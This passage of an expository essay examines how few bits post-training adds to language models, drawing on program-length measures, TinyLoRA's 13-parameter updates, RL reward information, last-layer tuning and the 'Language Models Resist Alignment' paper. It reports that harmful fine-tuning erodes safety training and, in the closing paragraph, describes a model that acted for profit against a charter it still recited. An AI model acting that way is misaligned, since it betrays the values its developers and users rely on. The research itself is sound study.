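Without adaptation, Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches reference translations. Prompts mostly worked best among the shortest programs, training sets among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

The shortest programs contain less information about the task than their length suggests. The scripts for prompts and small training sets, which only load a model and feed it text, take about 2,800 to 3,700 bits. In the program that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, that leaves about 650 to 1,500 bits for anything about mathematics. A different programming language would change the program's length by a constant, which at this scale could be as large as the rest of the program.

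Raising the score from 72.2% to 78.4% required a program about 275 times as long. That program is roughly as large as LIMA's training set, and even the longest programs did not score substantially higher.

### Why post-trained models need so little

The team repeated the search with SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B before any training, after pre-training and after post-training. With random weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% in mathematics, so pre-training clearly makes good performance possible. The pre-trained models still needed programs ranging from hundreds of kilobytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, whereas the post-trained models gained hardly anything from programs longer than about 10⁴ bits. Post-trained SmolLM3 reached 82.8% in mathematics, compared with 58.4%, the best the team found after pre-training alone.

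In a lay summary of their work, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that short programs support "the intuition that post-training does not add much new information". The comparison of pre-trained and post-trained models points the other way. Write W₀ for the pre-trained weights and W for the post-trained ones. One way to solve a task from W₀ is to rebuild W and then run the short program that works on W. Therefore

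C(T_δ | W₀) ≤ C(T_δ | W) + K(W | W₀) + c

where K(W | W₀) is the length of the shortest program that turns the old weights into the new ones. If a score really takes five million bits to reach from W₀ and only ten thousand from W, post-training must have put at least 4.99 million bits into the weights, apart from the constant. The short program works because post-training has already supplied the rest.

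This is a strong suggestion rather than a proof, because the team knows only upper limits for the pre-trained models, and someone may yet find a much shorter program for them. The figure of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits for SmolLM3 is far too high. It is the size of all three billion weights at 16 bits each, since the longest programs contain a complete fine-tuned model. The data used to train that model compress to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that contains the data and repeats the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. Even that program would be about 3,000 times as long as the programs that suffice after post-training.

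Post-training for both model families also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so a post-trained model may need only a short program because it has already been trained on the tasks in the test. Developers also often add a "mid-training" stage between pre-training and post-training, which for SmolLM3 used 3.2 trillion tokens. If the pre-trained models in this comparison came from the end of pre-training, mid-training accounts for some of the difference between them and the post-trained models.

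SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, far more than a few kilobytes of data. The short programs show how little is needed for one task at a time, but a finished assistant has to handle thousands of kinds of requests without a separate program for each.

### Twenty-six bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained weights much further. Ordinary LoRA has to train millions of numbers even at its smallest setting, because each addition must match the dimensions of a large weight matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks each frozen matrix M down into its strongest directions and allows training to recombine only those:

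M′ = M + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of M (the top two in the main experiments). Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training changes only the multipliers v, which many matrices can share. With enough sharing, a model with more than seven billion parameters has 13 trainable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

The team trained these parameters by reinforcement learning on the GSM8K problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and a program gave a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the others. Training then made the rewarded answers more likely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 91% of new problems with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

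Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to absorb under each method. A written solution contains many details, such as names, phrasing and the order of steps, and nothing marks which of them matter. A reward depends only on whether the answer was right. Features unrelated to correctness appear in both rewarded and unrewarded answers, so their effects cancel out over many samples.

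The size of the improvement from the 13 numbers is less clear, because the paper gives two scores for the model before training. The text and the main graph give 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table gives 88.2%, which would make the gain about three points and mean that supervised training made the model worse. The same table lists 76.0% for a smaller model in the same family, with three billion parameters. Differences in how the team posed or graded the problems might explain both figures, in which case part of the larger gain could come from the model learning the expected answer format.

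The main finding does not depend on this. On harder material, the same model's average score over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training changed only 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when it changed all the weights. So 26 bytes were enough for about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

The starting point matters more, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a post-trained assistant. The 208 bits come on top of everything its developers had taught it, so they are weak evidence of how many bits would turn a base model into an assistant. Llama models responded much less, reaching 85% only with about 500 trained parameters. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

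### Ninety thousand rewards and 208 bits

Reinforcement learning also seems to supply very little information. A reward that is either 0 or 1 holds at most one bit, however long the answer. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes why reinforcement learning's success is puzzling. In pre-training the model learns from every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets a single number.

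In the GSM8K experiment, the model answered each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so it received 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits. The total is lower because the rewards are partly predictable. If 76% of answers are right, a reward has an entropy of 0.80 bits, and at 91% it has 0.44 bits, which puts the total between 40,000 and 70,000 bits. It would be lower still if one knew which problems the model usually gets right.

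The final weights can hold at most 208 of these bits. So most of what the rewards recorded either repeated what earlier rewards had shown or was irrelevant to the final model, such as a chance slip in one particular answer. Similarly, a four-digit lock combination takes only 13.3 bits to write down, but finding it by trial and error takes about 5,000 attempts on average, since each failure rules out just one possibility.

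The 208 bits limit how much the finished model can have learned from training, while the 90,000 rewards indicate how much feedback the search needed. Similarly, a short description of the values a developer wants to give a model could exist and still take a great deal of human judgment to find.

In practice, 13 numbers may hold fewer than 208 bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise random token sequences, which nobody can compress or guess, and found that LoRA adapters retained 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number. At that rate 13 numbers would hold 26 to 44 bits, though the rate may not apply to so few, since the smallest LoRA adapter in the study had about 12,000.

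Tan and colleagues also compared how much information supervised training and reinforcement learning store about their training examples. They trained the same adapter by both methods on 2,000 sums with three-digit numbers, starting from a small Qwen model that got 77% right. Both methods brought it to about 94%. The researchers then measured how much better each adapter compressed the answers it had trained on than answers to similar sums, and subtracted the same figure for adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, supervised training stored 193 bits about its particular examples and reinforcement learning stored 57.

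In a second test, the team hid arbitrary codes among ordinary questions. For example, a question might ask for a certain user's code, with 49 as the only correct answer. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because a reward can only strengthen what the model already does from time to time. In 1,536 attempts at each of the most frequent two-digit codes, the model gave at most ten correct answers, and it never produced an eight-digit code.

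So the limit of one bit per reward matters most for behavior that the model would almost never produce on its own. If a base model often writes honest answers, rewards can make it do so consistently. A developer who wants the model to follow an arbitrary or unusual rule would have to demonstrate the rule or write it down.

### A large search for a small result

The 4,358 bits and the 26 bytes don't include the search that found them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained some adapters on hundreds of thousands of examples but counted only the adapter. This is the right way to count, because anything learned in the search that affects the model's behaviour has to be in the final program. The same holds for a prompt that a writer picks from a thousand drafts.

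Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use this deliberately. They first trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a large adapter, which left it free to explore. They then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it token by token, and rounded each trained number to one of five levels. The TinyLoRA version kept 84% to 97% of the first version's performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, so Morris and colleagues' finding extends beyond mathematics. Bridgewater (2026), the investment firm where two of the three researchers work, puts the size of the final update at a few kilobytes.

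A small update also has little room to memorise its training examples, which allowed the team to calculate how far its accuracy on new questions could fall short. With b bits and m training prompts, the main part of the possible shortfall is

√(b ln 2 / 2m)

For 8,000 bits and 450,000 prompts, this comes to about eight percentage points. The calculation holds for any search procedure because it depends only on the length of the result. It covers only new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, but a model's values often matter most in unfamiliar situations.

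### Opposite behaviours can both be cheap

All these figures come from programs that worked, so they can show that few bits are enough for a given score, but not that a task needs many. On the tasks the teams chose, the evidence that few bits are enough is very strong.

But those tasks have little to do with values. People with different values agree on the answer to a word problem and on whether a text contains a comma. The program only has to get the model to do what it can already do, without specifying whose standard to follow. This is like the toy case in which all 16 rules give the same answer.

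In principle, researchers could define a task for conduct in the same way. The inputs would be requests, and the scoring function would rate each response by some person's values. The scoring function is part of the task, so it doesn't count toward the program's length. But to score well, the program would have to encode how that person's judgments differ from those the model would otherwise follow. Nobody has measured how long such a program would need to be.

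The URIAL prompt hints at how few bits a crude version of the task might take. It made Llama-2-70B almost as safe as Meta's post-training did, and a program built on it would stay under about 7,000 bits, even with a script. General harmlessness, at least on that test, takes few bits. Finer judgment could take many more. Serious conflicts between considerations are too rare to affect an average score much, so researchers would have to demand a nearly perfect score or test the conflicts separately. In mathematics, the last few points took by far the most bits.

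A low complexity also does not show which behavior a model tends toward, since a short prompt can make it polite or ruthless. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, the model contains a lot of information about both tasks, because access to its weights makes both much easier. The 208 bits of the TinyLoRA update could hold any three complete rankings of the 21 principles, since each ranking takes 66 bits whatever its order.

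### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did measure harmful answers. They define superficiality by where a change to the model takes place rather than by how many bits the change contains. A language model processes its input through many layers, and a final linear layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if a change to this last layer can supply it, because such a change affects the choice of words but not how the model relates one part of the text to another.

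Researchers trained only the last layer of Llama 2 base models to imitate the token probabilities of Meta's post-trained chat versions. They also tested the base models with the URIAL prompt and after training them with LIMA's method.

| Model | Maths problems right (%) | Harmful answers (%) | True and informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.7 | 66 | 34 |
| 7B, URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 7 | 41 |
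| 7B, LIMA | 5.8 | 84 | 42 |
| 7B, new last layer | 14.0 | 0 | 66 |
| 7B, Meta's post-training | 23.0 | 0 | 68 |
| 13B, base | 6.6 | 80 | 23 |
| 13B, URIAL prompt | 17.7 | 5 | 50 |
| 13B, LIMA | 11.4 | 82 | 51 |
| 13B, new last layer | 22.6 | 0 | 55 |
| 13B, Meta's post-training | 32.4 | 0 | 71 |

The new last layer brought all the improvement in safety but on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics. In one example, the model with the new layer set out a shopping bill step by step, as the chat version did, but added up the total incorrectly. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training is largely but not entirely superficial, and that reasoning and the use of context need deeper changes.

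Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what one linear layer can express. When they trained only the last layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. The last layer of the smaller Llama 2 has about 131 million weights, ten million times as many as the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained, which act on matrices throughout the model. A change to the last layer alone can therefore be much larger than one that reaches deeper layers. The result in mathematics shows that some changes have to reach deeper layers, but it doesn't show that they take many bits.

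The safety result is good evidence that base models already represent blatantly harmful requests differently from others, because the last layer can only use distinctions made in earlier layers. Chen and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, where a refusal normally begins. But their test consists of openly harmful questions, so a model can get a perfect score by refusing all of them. It is still unclear whether a model could also learn when to refuse in doubtful cases with only a new last layer.

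In the LIMA rows, training by LIMA's method made the models better at mathematics and more truthful, but it increased harmful answers from 66% to 84% in the smaller model and from 80% to 82% in the larger one. This is probably because LIMA's examples mostly teach a model to answer whatever the user asks, and 13 refusals in a thousand examples did not offset this. A few bits about conduct improved safety more here than a million bits that were mostly about other things. The URIAL prompt is far shorter than LIMA's training data, but it states a rule against harmful content, and with it the rates fell to 7% and 5%.

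### The argument from relative size

Pre-training uses at least hundreds of times as much data as post-training, and *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imbalance makes alignment fragile. The paper won a best paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" treats a model as a limited-capacity compressor of several datasets. When the model is trained on a small new dataset, it loses some of its fit to the old ones. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the loss of fit for each old dataset is inversely proportional to its size. It compares the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. SmolLM3 was trained on about 8 trillion tokens in the first stage of pre-training and 37.5 billion in post-training, a ratio of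 about 213. By this rule, a little further training would disturb its fit to the post-training data about 213 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data.

Ji and colleagues' experiments agree with the prediction. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pre-training. The team takes this as a sign that models tend to revert towards their pre-trained behaviour. Part of the effect may arise simply because a model that scores higher has further to fall, and because examples to which it assigns very low probability change its weights more.

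They also saved models at successive points in fine-tuning and trained each on answers from the others. In every comparison, the training loss was lower when a later model was trained on an earlier model's answers than the other way round. They infer that moving back towards the pre-trained model is easier than moving away from it. But the two directions use different texts, and the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. If the earlier models' answers were more predictable, the loss would be lower even without any pull towards pre-training.

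The proof also has limits. It assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, and it describes a model trained on the combined datasets, so order plays no part. In practice, post-training comes last and can affect behaviour far more than its share of the data would suggest. Most importantly, the theorem is about how well a model predicts each dataset, which can differ from how it acts. In the experiment of Baines and colleagues, 164 examples of choosing profit affected the model's actions more than 190 million tokens about a charter did, although the model still recited the charter in conversation. It had probably lost little of its ability to predict the charter documents, as one would expect from the theorem, since they were the larger dataset.
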